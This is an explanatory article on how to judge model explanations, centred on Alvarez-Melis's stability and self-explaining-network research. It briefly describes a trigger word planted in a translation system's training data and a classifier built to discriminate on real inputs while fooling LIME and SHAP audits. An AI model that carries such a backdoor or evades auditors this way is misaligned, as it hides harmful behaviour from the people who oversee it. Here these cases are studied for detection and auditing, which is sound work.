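# David Alvarez-Melis on what makes model explanations trustworthy

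## Model explanations and Alvarez-Melis's work on them

A machine-learning model learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a patient's symptoms, into an output, such as a diagnosis. Many of the most accurate models are black boxes, meaning that their workings are either hidden from outsiders or too complex for a person to follow. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining what these models do. David Alvarez-Melis, a computer scientist at Harvard University, is among those who have asked how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. In 2018, he and Tommi Jaakkola, his doctoral adviser at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed three criteria that an explanation should meet and argued that popular methods did not meet them. Later, with colleagues at Microsoft Research, he argued that mathematical tests of this kind leave out the person who has to use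 the explanation.

### Explaining one prediction

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give the example of a model that predicts a patient has the flu. An explanation might be a short list of weighted symptoms, in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare the list with medical knowledge and decide whether to accept the diagnosis.

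This is a local explanation, which explains why a model gave one output for one input. It doesn't cover the model's outputs for other patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of a rejected loan application, where someone needs the reasons for that one decision. A scientist who wants to know what governs galaxy formation needs a global explanation, which covers the patterns the model has found overall.

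"Why" is a loose question, though, and most methods replace it with a narrower one. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) point out in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* that the narrower question is usually how much each input feature contributed to the output. The result is an attribution, which gives each feature a score for how much it counted for or against the output. Even this question has more than one reasonable answer, because "contributed" can mean several things, and the three best-known methods each define it differently.

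### LIME, SHAP and saliency maps

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is the method behind the flu example. It needs no access to the model's workings, only the ability to run the model. It starts by breaking the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. Then it makes many copies of the input with random parts missing, runs the model on every copy, and fits a simple linear model *g* to the results. In *g*, each part that is present adds a fixed amount to the prediction. LIME chooses those amounts to make the following sum small:

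$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here *f*(*z*) is the black box's output on the altered copy *z*, and *z′* records which parts *z* still contains. The weight π shrinks as *z* gets further from the original input *x*, so copies close to *x* count most in the fit. A cap on the number of parts keeps the list short, and the fitted amounts are the attribution.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that labelled newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem. They concede that a linear model may not fit if the black box behaves very irregularly even close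 to the input. A list of patches also cannot express some reasons. For example, if a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no single patch is responsible.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, a method based on game theory. SHAP starts from the model's expected output when nothing is known about the input. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. These changes depend on the order in which the features are revealed, so SHAP averages them over every possible order.

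A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Say a model's average probability of flu is 10%. Knowing only that the patient has a headache raises it to 30%, knowing only about the sneezing raises it to 20%, and knowing both raises it to 60%. If the headache comes first it adds 20 points and the sneezing adds 30. If the sneezing comes first it adds 10 and the headache adds 40. The averages are 30 points for the headache and 20 for the sneezing, and together they account exactly for the rise from 10% to 60%. For any number of features the score of feature *i* is

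$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features and *f*(*S*) is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

These scores are Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive attribution satisfies three conditions. The scores must sum to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. LIME is also an additive method, but its designers set its weights by rule of thumb, so it can violate the first or third condition. None of the conditions concerns whether similar inputs get similar explanations, which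 Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola later examined. Computing the scores exactly takes twice as many model evaluations with each added feature, so SHAP users normally work with approximations, which often assume that the features are independent.

Saliency maps are older and take less computation, but they require access to the model's internals. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of an image classifier's score with respect to every pixel, which takes one backward pass through the network. The map is brightest at the pixels where a small change would affect the score most. To test whether such maps carry information, the researchers used them to locate objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest, although their network had been trained only on labels, not on object positions. They made errors on 46.4% of the test images, compared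 with 29.9% for the winner, whose training had included positions. The maps do track where the object is, but a location contest can't establish whether they show what the classifier relied on.

LIME, SHAP and saliency maps are post-hoc explainers, which explain a model after training without changing it. The alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree or a points system simple enough to add up by hand. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has argued for using only models of this kind when the stakes are high. But Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observes that a deep enough decision tree, or a linear model with enough inputs, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, also grant that post-hoc explanation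 may be the only option for a model that is already trained.

### Alvarez-Melis's career and papers

Alvarez-Melis studied mathematics at ITAM in Mexico City and at New York University's Courant Institute before his doctorate at MIT. He then spent a few years at Microsoft Research and moved to Harvard, where his group mainly studies how datasets shape what models do, an approach that the Kempner Institute, the university's centre for research on intelligence, calls "data-centric". He has worked on explanation throughout his career, but always alongside other subjects. His 2019 doctoral thesis, for example, was about optimal transport, the mathematics of matching one distribution to another as efficiently as possible. On his Microsoft Research profile, he said his work on explanation aimed to build explanations into models and to bring them closer to the way people explain things.

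In 2017, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola published their own post-hoc explainer. In 2018 they published a paper on self-explaining networks, which compute an explanation as part of making each prediction, and a shorter companion paper. The companion, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measures how much existing explanations change when the input changes only slightly. Alvarez-Melis's project page, *Bridging the gap between model expressiveness and transparency*, also lists three papers from 2018 and 2019 with Guang-He Lee, a fellow researcher at MIT, on related ways of making models more transparent.

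Alvarez-Melis's work at Microsoft put more emphasis on people. In *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019), Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues drew on philosophy and cognitive science to propose explanations built from the weight of evidence. This is the logarithm of how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. The 2021 paper extended the idea and added interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners. Alvarez-Melis shares the positions in all of these papers with his co-authors.

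### The 2017 explainer

LIME and SHAP explain a single number, such as the probability of flu, but a translation system produces a sentence, which has several parts to explain. In *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) kept LIME's basic idea of varying the input and observing the output, but changed the form of the explanation. Their method returns groups of words, and each group links some input words to the output words that depend on them.

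The method starts by generating variants of the input sentence. Deleting words at random would mostly produce nonsense, so the authors used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a sentence into a list of numbers and rebuilds a sentence from that list. Adding a little noise to the numbers gives a sentence close to the original. From "Students said they looked forward to his class", the autoencoder produced variants ending in "his history" and "his period". The amount of noise matters, because with more of it the autoencoder produced "What having they: visit to his language?"

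The black box then translates every variant. For each word of the original translation, the method fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical model of yes-or-no outcomes. The regression predicts whether that word appears in a variant's translation, based on which of the original input words the variant contains. This gives an estimate of how strongly each input word is linked to each output word, and of how uncertain that link is. Finally, the method divides the words into groups so that the links cut between groups are as weak as possible, allowing for the uncertainty.

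The best evidence for the method comes from cases where the authors knew the right answer. They treated a pronouncing dictionary as the black box and used the method to match letters to sounds. On 100 entries they had aligned by hand, its error rate was only about ten points above that of a specialised alignment program trained on the full dictionary. They also planted a fault in a translation system. They put the word "However" at the front of the English side of about 6,000 training pairs whose French side used the informal "tu", then added a million pairs without that word. The trained system translated "However, you might think this is good" with "tu". The explanation linked "tu" strongly to "However", a connection with no basis in grammar. When the authors removed "However", the system switched to the formal register.

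They then turned to Microsoft's commercial translation service, which tended to choose masculine French forms for doctors and professors and feminine ones for dancers. The explanations linked "doctor" to the masculine "ce" and "charming" to the feminine "danseuse". These links are suggestive, and they were much weaker in a plural sentence where French required no choice of gender. But nobody outside Microsoft could check these explanations against how the service actually worked, as the researchers had been able to do with the fault they planted.

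None of these experiments measured whether a slightly different sentence would get a similar explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola studied that question a year later in their robustness paper. They divided explainers into those that use gradients and those that perturb the input, and concluded that the second group, which included LIME and their own 2017 method, was more prone to instability. They tested LIME and SHAP but not their own method, so the conclusion applies to it only because it belongs to the same group. Still, Alvarez-Melis was criticising a family of methods he had helped develop.

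### What should count as a good explanation

The field had not agreed on what explanations were for, a more basic problem that lay behind the 2018 papers. Lipton had complained that papers called models interpretable without defining the word, and that the word covered several different goals. Some researchers wanted users to trust a model, and others wanted hypotheses about cause and effect. Others wanted to know whether a model would still work in new conditions, whether it was fair, or what else it could tell a human decision-maker.

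Meeting one of these goals does not ensure meeting another. Lipton cites a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. This was accurate in the hospital data because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept patients with asthma alive. An explanation that reassured doctors about the model's accuracy would have served one goal and badly failed another.

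Lipton was especially wary of post-hoc explanations. If designers tune them to satisfy users, the explanations may be plausible but misleading. He also cautioned, without running an experiment, that a saliency map might look very different after a change to a single pixel. The robustness paper reports measurements of much the same problem. Lipton recommended that anyone proposing a post-hoc method set a clear objective and show evidence that the method achieves it.

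Doshi-Velez and Kim asked what such evidence would look like. They thought too much of the existing evaluation came down to "you'll know it when you see it," and they set out three kinds of test. The most demanding tests the explanation in its real use, for instance by checking whether doctors who see it catch more errors. A less demanding kind gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation. The least demanding involves no people and scores explanations on a formal property used as a proxy for quality. They thought this last kind was most appropriate once human studies had shown that the property was a good proxy, though they also allowed it for methods at an early stage.

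The 2018 criteria meet this call only partly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave numerical tests for two of them, faithfulness and stability, that need no human subjects. They assessed the third, explicitness, by looking at examples. They did not study whether people do better with explanations that score well, a gap that Alvarez-Melis and his Microsoft colleagues criticised in 2021. The wider demand for rigour continues, and Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about the inside of a model be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

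Explicitness means that a person can understand the explanation immediately. Faithfulness means that the features with high scores are the ones the model actually relied on. Stability means that similar inputs get similar explanations. An explainer can meet one criterion without meeting another. For example, one that gave every input the same scores would be perfectly stable but unfaithful to almost any complex model.

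## Stability: whether similar inputs get similar explanations

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave two reasons for wanting explanations to be stable. The first is that people will assume a local explanation also holds for similar inputs. A doctor who learns that a headache was the main reason for a diagnosis of flu will assume the same is true for a patient whose temperature is a tenth of a degree higher. If it isn't, the explanation may give a false sense of understanding. The second is that people can use an explanation as a simple stand-in for the model, for instance to guess the output if one symptom were milder. The stand-in is only useful near the original input if it stays roughly the same there.

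### The local Lipschitz estimate

To measure stability, they treated the explainer as a function *e* that takes an input and returns a list of scores. A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a limit on how much its output can change per unit of change in its input. They applied this idea around one input at a time, since there is no reason for two very different patients to get the same explanation. The local Lipschitz estimate at an input *x* is

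$$\hat{L}(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|e(x')-e(x)\|_2}{\|x'-x\|_2}$$

The double bars stand for distance, and ε is the maximum distance from *x* that the search covers. The estimate is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input, among inputs within that distance.

In an invented example, two inputs lie 0.05 apart. The attribution for one input is (0.8, −0.1), so the first feature counts strongly for the output and the second slightly against it. The attribution for the other is (0.2, 0.5), so the second feature matters most. Each score differs by 0.6, so the distance between the attributions is √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85. Dividing that by the distance between the inputs, 0.05, gives a ratio of about 17. If the inputs were 0.5 apart, the same attributions would give a ratio of only about 1.7.

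Finding the largest ratio is harder than computing a single one. Most explainers don't provide a gradient that a search could follow, and each explanation can take many runs of the model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which estimates how the ratio varies from the inputs tried so far and uses that estimate to choose the next one. They allowed 200 evaluations per search, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. The search can miss the worst case, so the true maximum may be higher than the estimate. If anything, the smaller budget makes LIME and SHAP look more stable than they would with a longer search.

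Some inputs, such as the categories in a criminal record, can't change by small amounts. For these, the paper has a second version of the estimate, which takes the maximum only over examples in the test set within ε of *x*. This version needs no search, but it is a weaker test because it can't detect a jump in the explanation where the test set has no examples.

### Seven explainers under small changes

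The experiments used a radius ε of 0.1 and compared seven explainers, including LIME, SHAP and saliency maps. Three others also work backwards through the network. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, integrated gradients adds up gradients between a blank reference image and the real one, and layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back one layer at a time. The seventh, occlusion, covers parts of the input and records how the output changes.

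The simplest experiment had only two input features. LIME and SHAP gave steady explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points and often differed between the two methods.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on benchmark datasets and explained them with LIME and SHAP. The other five explainers need access to a network's internals or were unavailable for this kind of model. In one example from a dataset of Boston house prices, two almost identical inputs got considerably different explanations. For COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, they used the finite-sample version on about 600 test examples.

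The researchers tested all seven explainers on handwritten digits. Adding a little random noise to a digit barely changed the network's confidence in its answer, but it changed the explanations considerably, and sometimes dramatically for LIME and occlusion. When the researchers searched for the worst nearby input instead, every explainer did badly. LIME did worst, which they attributed to its scoring a few large patches of the image.

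The last experiment used only a few photographs because the search took so much computation on images of that size. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found an altered version that looks almost the same to a person. The network's probability for "bull mastiff" moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map changed markedly. So although the gradient-based explainers did better overall than those that perturb the input, they could still be quite unstable.

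The paper sets no ideal value for the estimate because it holds that a reasonable value depends on the use, so its results only compare explainers. These comparisons need some care because different explainers score on different scales, and multiplying all of an explainer's scores by ten makes its estimate ten times larger without changing which features look important. LIME also draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Dividing that difference by a very small distance produces a large ratio, and the paper doesn't separate this noise from real sensitivity to the input.

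In a parallel study, *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) avoided the problem of scale by comparing which pixels ranked highest. They took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and altered them without changing the predicted label. Randomly shifting every pixel value up or down by 8 left, on average, less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after. This held for all three explainers they tested: simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation).

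Deliberate attacks disrupted the explanations far more. In one image, the researchers moved the focus of the saliency map from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as a trailer truck. They worried that someone could use such changes to draw a doctor's attention away from the relevant part of a scan. With this second study, the basic finding no longer depends on one measure or one set of explainers.

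### When the model itself is unstable

It is less clear that the explainers cause the instability, and Ghorbani and colleagues argued that they don't. A saliency map measures how sensitive the network is at one exact input. If that sensitivity really differs at a neighbouring input, both maps are correct and the instability comes from the network.

A model's gradient can change sharply even when its output barely moves. Suppose a model has one input and computes *f*(*x*) = 0.001 sin(1000*x*). Its output never moves more than 0.001 from zero, but its gradient is cos(1000*x*), which swings from 1 to −1 when the input moves by about 0.003. An explainer that reports the gradient would be exactly right at both points, but its local Lipschitz estimate would be above 600. So the two saliency maps could both have been accurate, even though the bull mastiff's probability was nearly constant.

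Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised the same question and said the answer depends on what the explanation is for. They imagined an image classifier that relies on both the object and background noise, where the noise matters only for some inputs. Someone debugging the classifier wants an exact account of what influenced the output, including the noise. But someone who wants to understand both the model and the thing it models, such as a disease, needs to know which aspects the model uses consistently. They argued that an explanation for this second purpose may have to be more stable than the model itself.

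This is a sensible distinction, but an explanation that is more stable than the model leaves out something the model did. A doctor deciding whether to accept a particular diagnosis may need to know what was left out, so a high estimate of instability can't count as a fault until someone has said what the explanation is for.

Later theory clarifies how much stability an explainer can get from the model it explains. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) defines an explainer's "astuteness" as the probability that two nearby inputs get explanations no further apart than a chosen multiple of the distance between the inputs. Astuteness describes typical pairs of nearby inputs, whereas the local Lipschitz estimate measures the worst pair.

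Their result for SHAP is easiest to follow when the model is smooth everywhere nearby, so that its output changes by at most *L* times the change in the input. SHAP averages differences between two outputs. When the input moves, each output can change by at most *L* times the distance, so the score can change by at most 2*L* times the distance. Combining the scores of all *d* features gives

$$\|e(x')-e(x)\|_2\le 2\sqrt{d}\,L\,\|x'-x\|_2$$

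The guarantee is loose. With 100 features and an *L* of 0.5, it still allows a ratio of 10. It guarantees some stability for smooth models but doesn't imply that rough models have unstable explanations. Khan and colleagues tested the link between smoothness and stability by training the same network with a strong limit on its roughness, a weak limit and no limit. Explanations from SHAP and two other explainers became more stable as the limit tightened. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) derived similar bounds for the wider family of explainers that work by removing features, and also found that smoother models had more stable attributions.

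These results partly support Ghorbani and colleagues, but explainers can also cause instability. For tabular data, LIME can sort each feature's values into bins. Khan and colleagues note that two inputs on either side of a bin's edge can then get completely different explanations, however close the inputs are and however smooth the model is. The source of instability is harder to identify for the random forests in the 2018 experiments, because a forest's output changes in steps. Some of the instability measured there probably came from the forests, but the paper doesn't report how much.

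A fairer test would compare the explanation's sensitivity with the model's own. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) contains a related theorem. When an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, the gap between the two sets a minimum for how unfaithful the explanation must be at some nearby input. This gives a reason to object to excess instability without requiring explanations to be smoother than the model. The field has not settled on a standard version of such a test. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) still calls for a measure that separates an explainer's faults from the network's, and proposes one.

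If smoother models have more stable explanations, one way to improve stability is to change the model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining networks do this with a training penalty on unstable explanations.

### Explanations that hardly change at all

An explainer that gives every input the same scores is useless, but its local Lipschitz estimate is zero, the best possible value if lower is always better. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), which compares the properties researchers want explanations to have, warns that minimising sensitivity without any other constraint leads to this kind of explainer. It also cites a result that smoothing an explanation can make it more faithful under some assumptions, so stability and faithfulness don't always conflict.

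The 2018 paper set no ideal value, which left this problem open. When Alvarez-Melis and colleagues used the estimate again in 2021, they also counted very small values as a fault, because such values indicate an explanation that doesn't respond enough to the input. They wrote that in most settings values should be "below 1 but bounded away from 0". By that standard, explanations built from the weight of evidence did at least as well on average as LIME and SHAP on all but one of their datasets.

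The new lower limit deals with the constant explanation, but the cutoff at 1 is hard to defend as a general rule. Weight-of-evidence scores are logarithms of ratios, while LIME and SHAP here divide up a probability, and changing the units would move any of these scores across the cutoff.

A lower limit also fails to catch an explainer that responds to the input and ignores the model. Julius Adebayo and his co-authors showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that this happens with methods in real use. They began with an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in an image. It uses no model or training data, yet its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. Similar images have similar edges, so an edge detector could do well on a stability test while explaining nothing about any classifier.

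They proposed two checks. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing the network had learned was left. At each stage they compared the new saliency map with the original. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, because the shuffled labels have no real pattern to learn. If an explainer gives much the same map for this network as for a properly trained one, the map can't be showing what the properly trained network learned about how images relate to labels.

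Plain gradients passed both checks, as did GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which throws away negative values as it works back through the network, failed, as did its combination with GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed even when every layer was random.

With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a person could still see the bird from the photograph in the map. Both methods multiply the gradients by the input, so the shape of the input is visible in the map whatever the gradients are. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that looking at maps is a poor way to judge them, and that a person who sees the outline of a bird is likely to take it as a good reason for the label "bird".

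*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the checks depends on the data. It used purpose-built images that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and produced maps visibly different from those for a random network, so it passed the checks, as plain gradients did. Failure on ordinary photographs is therefore good evidence that a map shows little about the model in that setting, but the method may still work on other data. Passing is only weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a map can depend on the model and still misrepresent it.

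### Concepts inside language models

Researchers now ask the same questions about sparse autoencoders, a common tool for interpreting large language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activations, which are long lists of numbers, using a few of many thousands of features. People or other models then label each feature with a concept, such as legal terminology, by looking at the texts that activate it.

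In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a counterpart to Adebayo's random-network test by training sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as features from trained models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact but held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing what the model knows. This result shows that a high score on these tests is poor evidence that trained features are meaningful, though it doesn't show that the features are meaningless, because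 the restricted autoencoders could still learn something.

The most direct evidence on stability comes from Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran the same kind of worst-case search as the 2018 paper, but on text. The search could change or add only one token (a word or part of a word), and they measured how many of the most active features stayed the same. In their main test, on a version of Google's Gemma 2, only about 20% to 30% of those features stayed the same after the worst single change. Changes aimed at imitating an unrelated text could nearly double the overlap with that text's features.

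Li and colleagues also checked whether the language model had changed, which the 2018 experiments couldn't fully settle. They trained simple classifiers to read one broad fact from the model's activations, such as whether a prompt was harmful. After the attacks, these classifiers missed the fact at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before, and usually much less. The model therefore still represented the main point of the text even though the list of concepts had largely changed, so most of the instability here seems to come from the explainer. The check covers only one coarse fact per dataset, though, so it may have missed other changes in the model.

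A worst-case token can also change a sentence's meaning, so the researchers tried swapping one word for a synonym. This still replaced roughly 30% of the most active features, but it never switched on or off any of the individual features they had chosen to track. They suggested using the attacks to filter out unreliable features, and did not take their results as "a verdict against SAEs".

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found one cause of the problem. They studied autoencoders that keep only the *k* highest-scoring features for each input, and measured how often an active feature stayed active when someone rephrased the text. When they raised *k* from 32 to 128, the rate for rare features fell from 0.645 to 0.497, even though the autoencoder reproduced the model's activations more accurately. Quadrupling the number of available features had almost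 no effect.

Rare features are easily lost because they often score only just above the cutoff for selection, and a small change in wording lets a competitor overtake them. Among active features, those closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it. Some of these losses may be correct, since a rare feature can represent a particular wording that the paraphrase removed. Huang and colleagues added a training term that rewards the autoencoder for keeping a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors when the wording changes. On new texts, this raised the figure for rare features by 8.83 percentage points with little loss of accuracy.

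## Building the explanation into the model

An explainer applied to a finished model can give very different explanations for similar inputs, or explanations that hardly depend on the model. Researchers can look for better explainers, or they can build models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for replacing black boxes with such models wherever a mistake could seriously harm someone, as in bail decisions or medicine.

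### Explaining a black box or replacing it

Rudin's main argument is that a simple explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

Even an explanation that reproduces all of a model's outputs may misdescribe how the model produced them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. An explainer could imitate such a model quite well with a rule about race, although the model does not use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted its own linear model to the scores and concluded that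 COMPAS depended on race.

This argument is strongest against an explanation used in place of the whole model. A local explanation could be right, since it only has to be accurate near one input, but its reader still doesn't know how far from that input it stays accurate.

Rudin also disputes the common belief that accuracy requires a black box. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a learning algorithm called CORELS found three rules that did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Using fewer factors also leaves less room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. In a project on New York City's power grid, the algorithms that Rudin's team tried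 differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find faults in the data, and fixing those improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Under a weaker version, sellers would have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Rudin concedes that such models take expertise and heavy computation to build, that companies profit from secrecy, and that too broad a rule could drive firms away from useful work. Most of the evidence comes from tables of meaningful features, such as age and prior arrests. There is less evidence for images and text, where black boxes have the clearest advantage.

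*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest developer could exploit post-hoc explainers. LIME and SHAP feed the model altered copies of an input, and these often look unlike real data. The researchers trained a detector to tell the copies from real data and built a classifier around it. If an input looked real, the classifier decided purely by race or, in a dataset of loan applicants, by gender, but it used a harmless feature if the input looked like an altered copy. Real people would therefore get discriminatory decisions, while the explanations would be based mostly on the harmless behaviour.

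The trick worked almost perfectly on LIME. SHAP was harder to fool, but in most cases the sensitive feature still no longer ranked first. The version built to fool SHAP also made some unintended decisions on real cases, because its detector sometimes mistook them for altered copies. These results don't show how often LIME and SHAP mislead people about honestly built models. But a regulator who can only query a model can't rely on either method to find discrimination, which would be visible in a published list of three rules.

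In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues describe two camps. One believes that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and the other that black boxes can be explained too, even if it is hard. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola took a position between them. They accepted post-hoc explanation for existing models, but wanted new models to have explanations built in. Unlike Rudin's rule lists, their models don't have to be simple as a whole, as long as they behave simply around each input.

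### From linear regression to a self-explaining network

Their design starts from linear regression, which multiplies each input feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. People can understand such a model because the features are things someone measured, each coefficient shows how strongly its feature raises or lowers the output, and the contributions are added together.

The next step is to have a neural network compute the coefficients from the input. A headache could then count strongly towards flu in a patient with a fever and only slightly in a patient without one. This makes the model far more powerful, but the coefficients may no longer mean anything. For example, the function *f*(*x*) = *x*² has the required form if the coefficient is *x* itself. At *x* = 3 the coefficient is 3, which suggests that a small increase in the input raises the output by three times as much.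 It actually raises the output by about six times as much, because the coefficient grows along with the input. A coefficient is informative only if it stays nearly constant around each input.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then replaced raw features with concepts. A single pixel means little to a person, while a doctor examining a scan for a tumour looks for irregular or elongated shapes. The concepts can come from experts, or a second network, the concept encoder, can learn them. With *k* concepts, the model computes

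$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta(x)_i\,h(x)_i$$

where *h*(*x*)ᵢ is how strongly concept *i* is present and θ(*x*)ᵢ is its relevance, the coefficient for this particular input. Suppose two concepts have values of 0.9 and 0.2, and their relevances are 2.0 and −1.5. The first contributes 1.8 and the second −0.3, so the output is 1.5. The explanation consists of these concept values and relevances, and the model has used exactly those numbers to reach its output. A classifier has a separate set of relevances for each class and chooses the class with the highest total.

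The general definition allows other ways of combining the contributions than a plain sum. It calls a model self-explaining if it applies some function *g* to the contributions and meets five conditions:

- *g* combines the contributions without interactions between them, and its response to each one runs in a single direction.
- That direction is upwards, so a larger contribution never lowers the output.
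- The relevances change slowly as the concepts change. Around any input *x*₀ there is a number *L* for which ‖θ(*x*) − θ(*x*₀)‖ ≤ *L*‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*₀)‖.
- A person can interpret each concept.
- There are only a few concepts.

A plain sum, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used in all their experiments, satisfies both conditions on *g*. Whether the concepts are few and clear enough depends on the application. Training has to make the relevances change slowly.

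### Training the relevances and the concepts

To keep the relevances steady, the training procedure compares how the output really responds to the input with how it would respond if the relevances stayed fixed. It penalises the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta=\left\|\nabla_x f(x)-\theta(x)^{\top}J_x^h(x)\right\|$$

Here ∇ₓ*f* is how the output actually responds to a small change in each input feature, and *J* is how each concept responds to the same changes. For *f*(*x*) = *x*² at *x* = 3, with the input itself as the only concept, the gradient is 6 and the relevance is 3, so the penalty is |6 − 3| = 3. For *f*(*x*) = 2*x* with a relevance of 2, the penalty is zero. The penalty is only a proxy for steady relevances, because if one relevance rises while another falls so that their effects on the output cancel, the changes add nothing to the penalty.

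When the network has to learn its own concepts, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want them to preserve the relevant information, overlap little and mean something to a person. A decoder tries to rebuild the input from the concept values alone, and training penalises the reconstruction error. A sparsity requirement encourages the network to describe each input with only a few concepts. The complete objective is

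$$\mathcal{L}_y+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_\theta+\xi\,\mathcal{L}_h$$

where the first term is the classification error, the last is the reconstruction error, and λ and ξ set the strength of the two penalties. The network learns its concepts, relevances and predictions together.

The concepts learned with this objective have no names, so the researchers showed each one through its prototypes, the few training examples in which it was strongest, and left viewers to work out what these had in common. In a network trained on handwritten digits, one concept's prototypes were mostly 7s, and it seemed to represent diagonal strokes. Another concept's prototypes were mostly stylised 2s.

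The concepts were cruder for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and many of them captured a dominant colour or a pattern such as stripes. When the network mistook a deer for a ship, its explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer". This helps to find the fault, but a person would recognise a deer by very different features.

### Accuracy and stability on small benchmarks

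On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the network classified 99.11% of test images correctly without the gradient penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty tried. On the COMPAS data, it predicted the tool's own risk scores with 82.02% accuracy, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. Its accuracy on CIFAR10 was 78.56%, which the researchers considered normal for a network of that size.

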